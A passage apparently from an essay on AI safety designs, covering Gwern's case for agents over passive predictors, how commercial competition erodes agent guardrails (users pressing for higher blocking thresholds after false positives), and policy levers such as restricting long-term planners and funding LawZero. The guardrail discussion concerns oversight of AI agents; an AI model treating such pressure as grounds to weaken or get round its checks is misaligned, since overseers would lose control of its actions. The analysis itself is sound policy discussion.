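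Gwern's argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Today's systems first gained their broad abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing their data or experiments, which is close to the passive learning he expected to fall behind. Prediction turned out to be a much better starting point than his argument suggested, but developers then made large gains in mathematics and programming by training on results. Bengio and colleagues still dispute that science needs agents, and argue that a predictor could help design experiments by estimating which would be most informative.

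Competition weakens some safeguards more than others. A guardrail lets a company keep its agent, and a company that has had to explain a break-in has a commercial reason to want one. But guardrails also slow agents down. If one wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt about 95% of runs with 300 actions at least once, and users would soon ask for a higher threshold for blocking. Shaping a model's character is easier to sustain, because customers also prefer an assistant that is honest with them. Strict limits on training are the hardest to sustain, since they hold back the abilities that companies are competing over.

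The economic objection is a prediction about what developers will do if nothing stops them. It doesn't show that the safer designs can't work. Governments could change the incentives, for example by restricting long-term planners but not imitators, as Cohen and Hutter propose. Governments can also fund research that the market neglects, as Canada and Germany are now doing with LawZero.
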